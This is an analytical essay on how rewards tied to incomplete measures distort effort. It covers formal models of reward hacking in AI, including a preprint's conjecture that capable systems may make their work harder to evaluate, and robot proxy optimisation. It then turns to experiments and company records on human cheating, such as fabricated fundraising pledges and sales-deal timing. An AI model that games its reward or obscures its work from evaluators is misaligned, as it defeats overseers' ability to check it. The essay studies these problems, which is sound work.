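A simple example shows how large the losses might be. A worker has 10 hours to divide between speed, which the employer measures, and care, which it doesn't. Each produces value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hour on either adds more value than the tenth. The best split is 5 hours on each, for a total value of 2 × √5, or about 4.47.

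Now suppose the reward halves the weight on care and leaves the weight on speed unchanged. The worker maximises

√(hours on speed) + ½√(hours on care),

and moves hours from care to speed until the last bit of time on each earns the same. That happens at 8 and 2. Total value falls to √8 + √2, or about 4.24, a loss of about 5%.

The worker has cut the time spent on care by 60%, but the company has lost little because the first few hours moved were worth almost as much in speed as in care. The loss grows as the reward favours speed more heavily. If the reward gives care no weight, the worker spends all 10 hours on speed, and the loss is 29%.

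The loss in this example is small because total value is a sum, so speed can make up for missing care. If value were instead the product of the two yields, moving from 5 hours on each to 8 on speed and 2 on care would reduce it by 20%, and putting no hours into care would leave no value at all, as with the builder. The loss also looks certain because the total is fixed at 10 hours, so the reward can only move effort around. But employers usually offer a bonus to get more effort. If the bonus raised the total to a little over 11 hours, with four-fifths of them still on speed, the company would be as well off as before.

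### Is neglect of unmeasured quality unavoidable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. Their preprint has a strong thesis, that any AI system its developers optimise will put too little effort into the qualities their evaluation doesn't cover, whatever training method they use. They derive it from four assumptions:

- The quality of an answer has several dimensions, such as accuracy and tone.
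- The evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are dimensions.
- The system responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a limited budget of effort, such as computation.

A fifth assumption, about tools, comes in later. Wang and Huang describe the assumptions as ones no alignment researcher should find deniable. But the proof also needs a less obvious one about how the system divides its effort. Let wᵢ be the true value of quality i, rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ the extent to which the evaluation, as opposed to the developer's goal, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang assume that the system behaves as if quality i had the weight

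- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Their *distortion index* is this weight divided by the true value wᵢ. If λ = ½ and the evaluation weights speed correctly, the index is 1 for speed and ½ for care, which gives the split of 8 and 2.

Those two lines already contain most of the conclusion. Every unmeasured quality loses the fraction λ of its weight, while every measured one loses less or even gains. With a fixed budget and diminishing returns, effort therefore has to move away from the unmeasured qualities. The argument is sound, but it mainly shows that a system will neglect whatever its reward undervalues most.

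The claim that distortion is unavoidable rests on the second assumption, but a counterexample shows that this assumption isn't enough. Suppose a reviewer gives each worker a single score equal to √(hours on speed) + √(hours on care), which meets the assumption because it uses one number for two qualities. A worker with ten hours maximises the score by spending five on each, and this is also the best split because the score equals the true value. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can steer a system in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled, but a worker with limited hours needs only one direction if it is the right one. In practice nobody knows how to build such a score for most work, which is a good reason to expect distortion, but that distortion comes from errors in the score rather than from using a single number.

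The index is a useful warning, but whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether it is above 1. Wang and Huang state that a measured quality with an index below 1 will get less effort than it should. Suppose the evaluation gives speed only 80% of its true value. The index for speed is then ½ × 0.8 + ½ = 0.9, so by their rule speed would get less than its ideal 5 hours. It actually gets about 7.6, because the index for care is still only 0.5.

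Wang and Huang think the index is more practical for AI than for staff, because developers can calculate how a reward model weights each quality before they release a system. But a company can also read the weights in its own bonus scheme. The true values and λ are harder to determine. Wang and Huang suggest asking experts for the true values, and estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

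### Does measuring a smaller share do more harm?

The fifth assumption concerns AI systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a customer database. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the system used it properly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passed the right search result to the database. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities, and 100 tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A developer who has the budget for five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and about 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

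They then conclude that distortion becomes worse, citing their earlier result. But that result shows only that there is some loss when part of the work is unmeasured, not that the loss grows with the unmeasured part. To test this, extend the speed-and-care example to many equally valuable qualities, still with λ = ½. Two versions give very different answers:

| Share of qualities measured | Loss if each measured quality has its true weight | Loss if a fixed total reward is shared among the measured qualities |
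|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| One in two | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| One in three | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| One in a hundred | 0.5% | 80.3% |

In the first version, the loss peaks when one in three qualities is measured, then shrinks to almost nothing as fewer are measured. Each measured quality attracts four times as much effort as an unmeasured one, but a few measured qualities can't draw much effort away from the rest. In the second version, the reward for each measured quality grows as fewer are measured. With one in ten measured, each counts for ten times its true value in the evaluation and attracts 121 times as much effort as an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang's conclusion may well be right for systems whose developers put intense pressure on a few scores, but they would need to add that pressure to their assumptions.

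Wang and Huang suggest testing the claim by giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring qualities that its evaluation leaves out, but their preprint reports no such experiment. They also conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that a sufficiently capable system will put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

### Pushing a proxy to its limit

In Wang and Huang's model, the system still gives some weight to the developer's goal. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a system that gives it none. A person cares about several attributes of the world but tells a robot about only some of them. The robot improves its proxy step by step, within physical limits, until it can't improve it further. Each attribute has a minimum level.

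The model draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, agreements that can't cover everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) earlier compared a developer's instructions to such a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They suggest building AI that can fill the gaps in its instructions from the surrounding rules and norms, as people do with contracts. The robot in the later model can't fill gaps this way.

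Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. In the speed-and-care example, the result is 10 hours for speed and none for care.

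This may not be a disaster, depending on how bad the lowest level is. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. One is *compactness*, which means roughly that, for any standard we set, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leaves it below that standard. The other is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

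Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of the four. True value rises at first and eventually drops below its starting level, whichever two the proxy includes.

### When the starting point decides the result

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that

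2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The true value, x + y, is highest at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, maximising it raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0, so the true value is also about 4.25. This is a loss if both features started at 3, for a total of 6, but a gain if both started at 2, for a total of 4.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one ends in harm and the other in benefit. The second start does better because it uses only 8 of the 20 units, while the first uses 16. Maximising the proxy brings the idle units into use, and this more than makes up for the lost beauty. A sales team that had been doing very little might improve in the same way under a crude quota.

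Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still holds, because it applies only when the minimum is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would still reach only about 4.32, and the total would be about −5.68. But the theorem gives no reason to think real minimums are that low.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much. The condition can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, because then every possible state, however extreme, is at least as good as that limit. Yet maximising a proxy can do harm even when the damage is limited.

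He proposes two replacements. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best possible state has at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all of those features to their minimums, so it can't lead to a best state. Neth's example meets this condition because beauty is at 3.32 in the best state. But even when Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy might still improve on the present state.

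*Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. The condition holds at 3 and 3, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at 2 and 2. Both conditions also require less precision about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance requires knowing only which states are better than others.

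Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion that Neth draws from it. By the first theorem, the omitted features end up at their minimums, and Actual Balance is the assumption that this would be worse than the present. It is useful because a manager can ask whether the call centre would be better off than it is today if its staff took no care at all, however fast they became. If the answer is no, pushing speed to the limit will do harm. The manager still won't know how far short of the limit to stop, and Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run.

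### Changing the measure or stopping in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each point they calculate an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much true value a little more of it adds for the resources it uses. With 8 hours spent on speed and 2 on care, more time on care adds value at twice the rate of more time on speed, so the employer should start rewarding care. They prove that a person can reach the best state by repeatedly giving the robot a proxy made up of the most and least sensitive attributes, provided the robot leaves everything else unchanged.

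Neth replies that this assumes away the original problem. The employer rewarded speed only because it couldn't measure care, but the remedy requires it to measure both. It is also hard to keep the other attributes unchanged if nobody can measure them.

An employer can sometimes pay to measure the goal itself, for example by having experienced staff listen to calls. Neth compares this cost with the gap between the best possible result and the result of maximising the proxy. In his example the gap is 6.64 − 4.25, so it would be worth paying up to about 2.4 to pursue true value directly. This holds from either starting point, even the one where maximising the proxy brings an improvement.

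He also suggests the less demanding approach of optimising for the proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else changes at the same time. A customer who gets a hurried answer in March may not leave until the contract ends in December, when a competitor's price cut could equally explain the loss.

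## Experiments that changed monitoring, goals or pay

The economic models assume that workers put their effort wherever it pays. An experiment can test this by changing how closely an employer checks results, or what target it sets, while keeping the rest of the job the same. The most relevant experiment took place in the call centres of an American company that raised money for charities by phone.

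### Invented pledges at a fundraising company

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer et al., 2002) analyses an experiment that a telephone fundraising company ran itself. Callers at its 16 sites earned a base salary plus a bonus that depended on how many people agreed to give. Callers reported the pledges themselves, and the company paid the bonus before any money arrived, so they could earn more by inventing pledges. Paying only for donations received would have removed most of the temptation, but the computer system couldn't link donations to callers, and the chief executive thought it wrong to make staff bear the risk that donors wouldn't pay.

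The company rang back a random sample of donors within hours. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number no longer worked, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. If the donor had changed their mind, it treated the pledge as bad luck. Each week it told callers and their supervisors about both the suspicious and the unlucky calls, and deducted both from the bonus. Since some suspicious calls were innocent, it dismissed only callers who had unusually many of them.

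Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over the previous 60 weeks the company had cut the audit rate at every site from 25% to 15% and then to 10%. In June 1994 it cut the rate to 5% at twelve sites. At the other four it raised the rate to 25% but reported only some of the results, so the rate visible to callers was much lower, and at one site it was zero. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. After eight weeks the company changed the visible rate again at three of the four sites.

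When callers saw no audits, the ratio of suspicious calls to verified pledges was 0.03 higher than under 25% audits. The average ratio was only 0.02, so this was a large increase. Nagin and colleagues also followed 156 individual callers at the four sites through the first two weeks:

| Site | Visible audit rate | Callers | Suspicious calls, first week | Suspicious calls, second week | Callers whose count rose |
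|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| B | 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| C | 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |
| D | 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |

These counts cover only the quarter of pledges that the company checked, so the true numbers were probably about four times as high. At Site D, 21 callers made at least one suspicious call that went unreported in the first week. They averaged 5.3 such calls in the second week, against 0.7 for everyone else. Across all four sites, callers made about 1.3 more suspicious calls in the second week for every one that went unreported in the first. The bad calls that the company blamed on luck fell at Site D from 40 to 27, so a run of unreliable donors doesn't explain the increase.

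The 1.3 figure probably overstates the effect of getting away with invented pledges, because a caller who invents them one week may well do so the next week regardless. Nagin and colleagues address this by using only the changes in audit rates that the company imposed, and by comparing callers with themselves in other weeks. This lowers the figure to about 0.7 over the whole experiment.

Comparing the sites gives weaker evidence than following the same callers as the visible rates changed. Callers at Site D already had about two suspicious calls each in the first week, before they could have known that the audits had vanished, while callers elsewhere had fewer than one. In the second week, 41% of callers at Site D made more suspicious calls than in the first, but so did a third of callers at Site C, where the visible rate had stayed at 10%.

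Callers seem to have noticed the change quickly. Nagin and colleagues roughly calculate that someone who invents four pledges a week under 10% audits has a one-in-four chance of a week with no suspicious calls reported, so one clean week is weak evidence that nobody is checking. If three such callers compare notes and find that all of them had a clean week, the evidence is stronger, because under 10% audits that would happen only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³).

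Many callers did not respond to the missing audits. In a typical week of the experiment, the median caller made almost no suspicious calls, while the caller at the 95th percentile made between 2.6 and 9.7. This variation between callers makes any comparison with AI harder, because a company may use a single model for every call.

### Calculation, conscience or impulse

Nagin and colleagues compare three accounts of why people cheat. In the *rational cheater* account, callers weigh the gains against the costs. Suppose each pledge earns a bonus b and the company checks a share m of pledges. An invented pledge then brings in

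b × (1 − m)

on average, because the company takes back the bonus if it finds out. The caller invents the pledge if this is more than the expected cost of losing the job plus the discomfort of cheating. Even with 25% audits the average gain is 0.75b, so the deduction alone can never make cheating unprofitable. Fear of dismissal or a guilty conscience has to do the rest. On this account, cheating should increase when audits disappear, especially among people who would lose little if the company dismissed them.

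In the *conscience* account, many people see honesty as part of who they are and don't look for chances to cheat. Fewer audits shouldn't affect them, and heavy checking could even backfire by showing that managers expect dishonesty. In the *impulse control* account, some people can't resist an immediate gain. A deduction at the end of the week might stop them, but the distant threat of dismissal won't, so how highly they value the job shouldn't matter much.

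All three fit into one model with different settings. For example, a person with a strong conscience is someone who feels very high discomfort from cheating. The rational cheater account predicts the increase at Site D, and the callers who didn't respond look more like people with a conscience.

A survey just before the visible rates changed gives some idea of who responded. It asked callers whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Among callers with a better than median opinion of the company, each unreported suspicious call in the first week went with 0.89 more in the second. Among the rest, the figure was 1.60, which is 79% higher. (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes this as 79% more bad calls, but the figure compares how strongly the two groups responded, not how many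 bad calls they made.)

This doesn't show that treating staff better would reduce cheating. The company didn't vary how it treated them, and callers who were already inventing pledges may have thought badly of the company to excuse themselves.

The rational cheater account explains the effect of the job's value less well. It predicts that callers who thought an equivalent job would be hard to find would be more careful, but they responded more strongly than the others, at 1.31 against 0.73. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of them had trouble controlling their impulses, which would hurt their job prospects and make them more likely to cheat. They may also have needed the money more, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

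The experiment has other limits. The company assigned the visible rates to the four sites at random, but it had picked those sites because their donations and bad calls tended to move together. Callers chose where to work, so Site D may have attracted different people. The company also paid about what many callers could earn elsewhere and had high turnover, and its callers spoke to each donor only once. Staff who expect to deal with the same customers for years might have more reason to be honest.

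### When checks on quality make people late

The fundraising study can't show whether audits harm other parts of the job, because it recorded only pledges. Belot and Schröder (2013) tested this in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*. They hired 91 students to take home 780 euro coins, worth €114.70, and identify each coin's value and country of origin. Students had to return the coins the next day at an exact time they had chosen. Belot and Schröder recorded whether students did the job badly, brought the coins back late or stole some.

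Belot and Schröder paid one group of students €20 without checking their work. In the other two groups, they checked one of the four boxes of coins. Students in one of these groups lost €1 if they made more than ten mistakes in that box, and students in the other lost €15 if they made more than two.

| | No checks | €1 penalty | €15 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
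| Average delay, in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Reported working time, in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 31 |

Belot and Schröder conclude that the large penalty reduced mistakes by 40%, and that either penalty made students about 35 percentage points more likely to be late. Theft didn't change. The thieves mostly took rare coins that collectors would pay extra for, and everything they stole had a total face value of €1.53.

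Belot and Schröder think the students were late because they resented the distrust and retaliated in the way that hurt them least. Careless work could cost them pay and theft would make them feel guilty, but lateness had no such consequence. The multitask model offers another explanation, that students took longer because they were being more careful. But working times barely differed, and students facing the €1 penalty were late without making fewer mistakes.

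Annoyance at an extra trip could explain the increase in lateness at least as well as resentment of the checks. Students without checks got all their money when they returned the coins, while the others had to make a second trip to collect the rest. That trip was required whether the penalty was €1 or €15, and lateness increased by the same amount in both cases. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

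The evidence that checks improved quality is weaker still. Mistakes fell by about a third, from 10.2 to 6.9. The 40% figure seems to come from reading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. Students also varied so much that the difference of 3.3 mistakes is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3.6 when calculated from the published averages and spreads, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The increase in lateness is better supported, although the average delay was under ten minutes.

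### Just short of the target

The fundraisers earned a bonus for exceeding pledge targets, so an invented pledge was worth most to someone who had nearly reached a target. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether people are more likely to lie when they are just short of a goal.

The researchers gave 154 students seven letters at a time and one minute to make as many words as they could, over seven rounds. They told one group only to do their best, gave a second group a target of nine words per round with no reward for reaching it, and paid a third group $2 each time they reached the same target. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They handed in their reports and word lists separately and without names. They did not know that each student's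 materials contained a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match the two.

Among students told to do their best, 10.5% overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid target and 30.2% of those with a paid one. The difference between the paid and unpaid targets could be chance, so people may be more likely to lie when they have a target, even without money. Most students didn't lie at all, and those who did had usually come close to the target. When they had made exactly eight words, students claimed nine or more in 4 of 27 cases with no target, 10 of 29 with an unpaid target and 16 of 33 with a paid one.

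Some of these could be counting mistakes, but careless students should report too few words about as often as too many. The do-your-best group roughly did so, while both groups with targets erred much more often in their own favour.

The false reports made the paid target look more effective than it was. Students with a paid target claimed success in 33% of rounds but achieved it in 24%. The figures for the do-your-best group were 13.5% and 12%. Someone who saw only the claims would think the paid target had raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but the true difference was about 12. The average number of valid words also rose, from 5.5 to 6.2, but this could be due to chance.

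The students' dishonesty had limits. Those in the paid group took their own earnings from an envelope of cash and could have taken all of it without being identified. Only one took more than the reported results justified, and the excess was one dollar. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the false report itself helps people justify taking the money.

A less demanding target might have produced less lying. The researchers set the target at a level that only the top tenth of students in a pilot study had reached, but told participants that many students had reached it. One of the main ways targets are supposed to help is by making people persist, and the one-minute limit left little time for that.

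Schweitzer and colleagues don't dispute that targets can help. They cite a review by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham of nearly 400 studies, most of which concerned the benefits of specific, difficult targets. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the harms. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argue in *Goals Gone Wild* that managers overprescribe targets. Locke and Latham disputed this, and Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, which compares targets to a strong medicine that can help but also causes systematic harm. The word experiment supports the claim that the harm exists, at least when people report their own results anonymously. It can't show whether the harm outweighs the benefits in an ordinary job.

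### Cheating and sincere confusion

Surrogation is sincerely mistaking a measure for the objective it represents, unlike inventing a pledge, which a caller knows is false. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term and tested how pay affects surrogation. In two experiments, people in the role of managers were most prone to it when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic objective, and less prone when their pay depended on several measures of the same objective.

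Pay makes surrogation worse, but a later study, *Surrogation*, found that having a measure was enough to cause it. The results support the idea that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two separate.

A fundraiser who sincerely believes that every pledge helps the charity might talk hesitant people into saying yes, only for many of them to cancel the next day. The charity would gain little, but the fundraiser would have nothing to hide and no reason to behave differently when audits stop. When audits stopped at Site D, the callers' suspicious calls increased while cancellations fell, which suggests that they were inventing pledges, not overselling. The students who made eight words and claimed nine also seem to have known what they were doing, since their mistakes so often favoured them.

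Surrogation needs a different remedy from cheating. A manager may come to believe that short calls are good service even when an audit would find every recorded handling time correct. Choi and colleagues' results suggest paying such a manager on several measures of good service, such as survey scores and repeat calls, so that the manager can't easily mistake any one of them for good service itself. That wouldn't stop someone from faking the numbers, and staff may have to trade one measure off against another, as Ridgway warned in 1956.

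### Random audits as a remedy

Random audits work best against people who know that they are cheating, and the main practical question is how many to do. A full-time fundraiser took about 160 pledges a week, so auditing 25% of them meant 40 extra calls, while auditing 2% would mean about three. At the four experimental sites, the ratio of suspicious calls to verified pledges was 0.031 higher when the visible audit rate was zero than when it was 25%. At visible rates of 2%, 5% or 10%, the ratio was only 0.006 to 0.008 higher than at 25%. On these figures, the first few audits provide most of the deterrence. Nagin and colleagues point to psychological research in which people exaggerate small risks but recognise when a risk is zero.

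The figures for all 16 sites are less encouraging, with an increase of 0.019 under 5% audits. However, twelve sites switched to 5% on the same day, so anything else that changed that summer could look like an effect of the audits. The experiment supports doing some audits that staff can see, but it doesn't show whether 2% is enough.

A company could also make up for infrequent audits with larger penalties. Suppose it adds a fine F for each suspicious pledge it finds, on top of taking back the bonus. Inventing a pledge then loses money on average if

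F > b × (1 − m) / m.

To make false pledges unprofitable on average, the fine must exceed nine bonuses with 10% audits and 49 with 2% audits. If 2% of genuine pledges look suspicious, an honest caller with 160 pledges a week would wrongly lose nine bonuses about every three weeks under 10% audits, or 49 bonuses about every 16 weeks under 2% audits. The average cost is similar, but a rare and very large fine is likely to seem more unfair, and the callers who thought worst of the company responded most to missing audits.

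Staff may also object less to audits they knew about from the start. When the fundraising company hired its callers, it told them it would check their pledges, and 81% of those who answered the survey still called it a good place to work.

An audit's usefulness also depends on what the auditor checks. Ringing donors back works fairly well because a genuine pledge is close to what the charity wants. Checking a call centre's handling times against the phone system would uncover altered records, but not customers whose problems staff had left unsolved. The company would have to ring a random sample of customers and ask whether their problems had been solved.

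## What company records show about bonuses and quotas

Company records cover months or years of ordinary work with real pay at stake, whereas most experiments on targets last hours or weeks and involve small sums. But harder work and gaming can both raise the figure a company pays for, so researchers using these records need other evidence to tell the two apart.

### A bonus for satisfied customers

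In April 2011, the Dutch call centre of a multinational telephone company began paying a quarterly bonus that depended only on a worker's net promoter score. Until then, team leaders had graded staff once a year, mainly on handling time and customer satisfaction, and the grade had determined a bonus of up to 8% of annual wages. The new bonus had five levels, from nothing to 12% of the quarter's wages. Management announced the thresholds in advance, and workers could look up their own score at any time. *Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) analyses the records of 388 workers from July 2010 to December 2011.

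The company collected the ratings by ringing back randomly chosen customers. Workers couldn't see which callers had agreed to a follow-up call or which ones the company would ring, so they couldn't save their best service for calls that would be rated or steer the survey towards happy customers.

Clemens and Sauermann estimate the effect of the individual bonus with a *difference-in-differences* design, which takes the change in scores after April 2011 among workers who qualified for it and subtracts the change among those who didn't. The second group consisted of people on probation, agency staff and those with fewer than 60 rated calls in a quarter, who received a bonus based on their department's average score instead. The comparison is needed because a price rise or a network fault that spring could also have changed scores. If the first group's score rose from 0.40 to 0.45 and the second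 group's from 0.40 to 0.43, the estimated effect would be 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the bonus. That assumption is more plausible for survey scores, which moved together in the two groups before the bonus, than for handling times, which diverged in some of those months.

Many workers qualified for the individual bonus only later, when they finished probation or left agency work. A simple version of the method would sometimes compare them with colleagues who already had the bonus, which can distort the estimate or reverse its sign. Clemens and Sauermann avoid this by comparing each newly qualified group only with workers who never received the individual bonus.

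They also rescale the score from its usual range of −100 to 100 to a range of 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 then means equal numbers of promoters and detractors, and a change of 0.05 equals 10 points on the usual scale.

| | All workers | More skilled half | Less skilled half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score before the bonus | 0.405 | 0.448 | 0.363 |
| Estimated effect on the score | −0.008 | +0.051 | −0.037 |
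| Handling time before the bonus, in seconds | 333 | 317 | 350 |
| Estimated effect on handling time, in seconds | +25.5 | +1.3 | +37.7 |

The average score didn't measurably change, though the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 9 points on the usual scale to a rise of about 5. Skilled workers improved by about 10 points. The less skilled didn't improve, and their calls became 11% longer. They may have tried and failed to give better service, or they may have stopped trying to be quick. The bonus also reduced working time by about an hour and a half per week. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that workers were avoiding the poor ratings that come with tiredness, but extra hours and ratings were almost unrelated in the data (correlation −0.046).

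The difference between skilled and less skilled workers is less certain than it looks. Clemens and Sauermann ranked workers on their scores and speed in the six months before the bonus, so the top half had probably had some luck that wouldn't last. This could distort the results if luck mattered more in one group than in the other. It may have mattered more in the comparison group, because customers had rated fewer calls by those workers, and their scores varied nearly twice as much from person to person.

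Suppose luck accounts for half of a high scorer's lead in the comparison group, and a quarter in the bonus group. Workers who were 0.1 ahead would then fall back by 0.05 in the comparison group and 0.025 in the bonus group, so a bonus that did nothing would appear to have raised skilled workers' scores by 0.025. It would also appear to have lowered less skilled workers' scores. Clemens and Sauermann try several other measures of skill, but these also use performance from before the bonus, so they don't remove the problem.

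### What protected the survey score

A bonus of up to 12% of wages didn't inflate the average score, which is evidence that setting a target doesn't always distort the measure. The obvious safeguard is that the score came from customers whom the company picked at random. Call-centre workers couldn't make up those customers' opinions the way the fundraisers studied by Nagin and colleagues, who reported their own results, could make up a pledge in seconds.

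Workers could still have asked every caller for a 9 or a 10. The comparison group had a reason to do this too, because its departmental bonus used the same score, and anything both groups did equally would cancel out of the estimate. The raw figures are also some evidence against widespread asking, which should have raised the share of promoters by more than was observed. Across the whole sample, that share rose only from 21.3% to 22.3% after the change, while the share of detractors fell from 43.6% to 38.3%.

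The incentive may also have been too weak to tempt people. Given the spread of ratings after the change, luck alone would typically put the score of a worker with 60 rated calls about 0.05 above or below its true value. The upper bonus thresholds were only 0.025 apart, so luck could easily move someone up or down two levels. This gave workers less reason to cheat or to work harder.

The same survey also asked whether the call had solved the customer's problem, and those answers would allow a more direct test. If recommendation scores had risen while fewer customers said their problem was solved, the target would have been corrupting the measure. Clemens and Sauermann use the answers only to check their ranking of workers by skill.

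### Why a threshold rewards moving a deal

Sales staff often have more control over when a result counts. Suppose a salesperson earns 5% commission on the first $300,000 of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. By the last week of March she has sold $300,000, and a customer plans to sign a $100,000 contract in the first week of April. She expects $200,000 of other sales from April through June.

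| When the customer signs | January–March sales | April–June sales | Her commission | Company revenue after commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, at full price | $300,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 | $570,000 |
| March, at full price | $400,000 | $200,000 | $35,000 | $565,000 |
| March, with 10% off | $390,000 | $200,000 | $34,000 | $556,000 |

The contract earns her a 10% commission in March but would earn only 5% in April. If the customer needs a 10% discount to sign a week early, she is still $4,000 better off, while the company is $14,000 worse off. She would gain from any discount smaller than 50%. If she had sold little by the end of March and expected to pass $300,000 easily by June, she might do better by delaying the contract.

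A lump-sum bonus creates a similar temptation, concentrated on the deal that takes a salesperson past the quota. A flat commission removes it, because at 7.5% on every sale, moving the contract would earn her nothing extra and a discount would reduce her pay.

### Discounts in software sales

Companies that sell large software systems to other businesses often have much steeper commission schedules. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a blog post about an early version of Ian Larkin's research, gives a typical schedule, with a rate that climbs from 2% for $100,000 of sales to 25% for $8 million. The post reports that the vendor Larkin studied made 75% of its sales on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first.

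Such bunching doesn't prove that salespeople were moving deals, because they might have worked hardest just before the deadline, or customers might have learned to wait for end-of-quarter offers. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) also finds that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would earn them more. He estimates that this cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

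*The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's method. He had records of nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, he calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. He then estimated how much larger the discount was when a deal closed in the best quarter for the salesperson. The average deal was worth about $350,000, and the vendor closed about 1,100 a year, so its loss comes to around $23 million to $31 million a year.

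This separates gaming from effort fairly well, because working harder explains why a salesperson closes more deals but not why the deals are cheaper when the commission rate is higher. One reader of Kwak's post, who reported 25 years in the industry, objected that executives chasing quarterly figures cause most late discounts, and that salespeople rarely have the authority to cut prices so far. Pressure from executives would help explain why discounts rise for everyone at the end of a quarter, but it explains less well why discounts vary with each salesperson's own commission. Managers who approved those discounts still share the responsibility.

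Larkin's estimate covers the cost of mispriced deals, not the net cost of the commission scheme. Kwak points out that the scheme may make salespeople work hard enough to outweigh the discounts. It may also attract overconfident people, who work for high commission rates that they are unlikely to reach. To calculate the net cost, the vendor would need to know how much it would have sold under a flat commission, which it can't work out from the discounts.

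### What happens in the month after the deadline

If a salesperson brings a deal forward to December, a later month loses that sale, whereas extra work in December need not reduce later sales. Researchers without price data can therefore look for a dip after the deadline as a sign that deals were moved.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year, and lower at the start, than in the middle. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, which helps to distinguish the effect of annual pay schemes from seasonal demand such as Christmas shopping. But Oyer had sales only for whole companies and did not see their pay contracts, so he couldn't follow what individual salespeople did as they neared a quota.

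Steenburgh (2008) studied the contracts and monthly sales of 2,570 salespeople at a large maker of office equipment from 1999 to 2001. The company paid quarterly bonuses, a larger annual bonus and a higher commission rate for sales beyond the annual quota. When Steenburgh first ignored the quarterly bonuses and looked only at total sales, December's sales appeared about 20% above normal and January's about 29% below, as if salespeople had only moved deals from January to December. After he allowed for the quarterly bonuses, January's dip offset only 41% of December's rise.

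The correction matters because the quarterly bonuses also raise sales. Suppose a company sells 100 units in an ordinary month, 130 in March, June and September, 150 in December and 90 in January. December is 50 above normal and January is 10 below. Someone who treats every month from February to November as ordinary will put the normal level at 109. Measured against that level, December is only 41 above and January is 19 below, so moved deals appear to explain almost half of the peak when they could explain at most a fifth.

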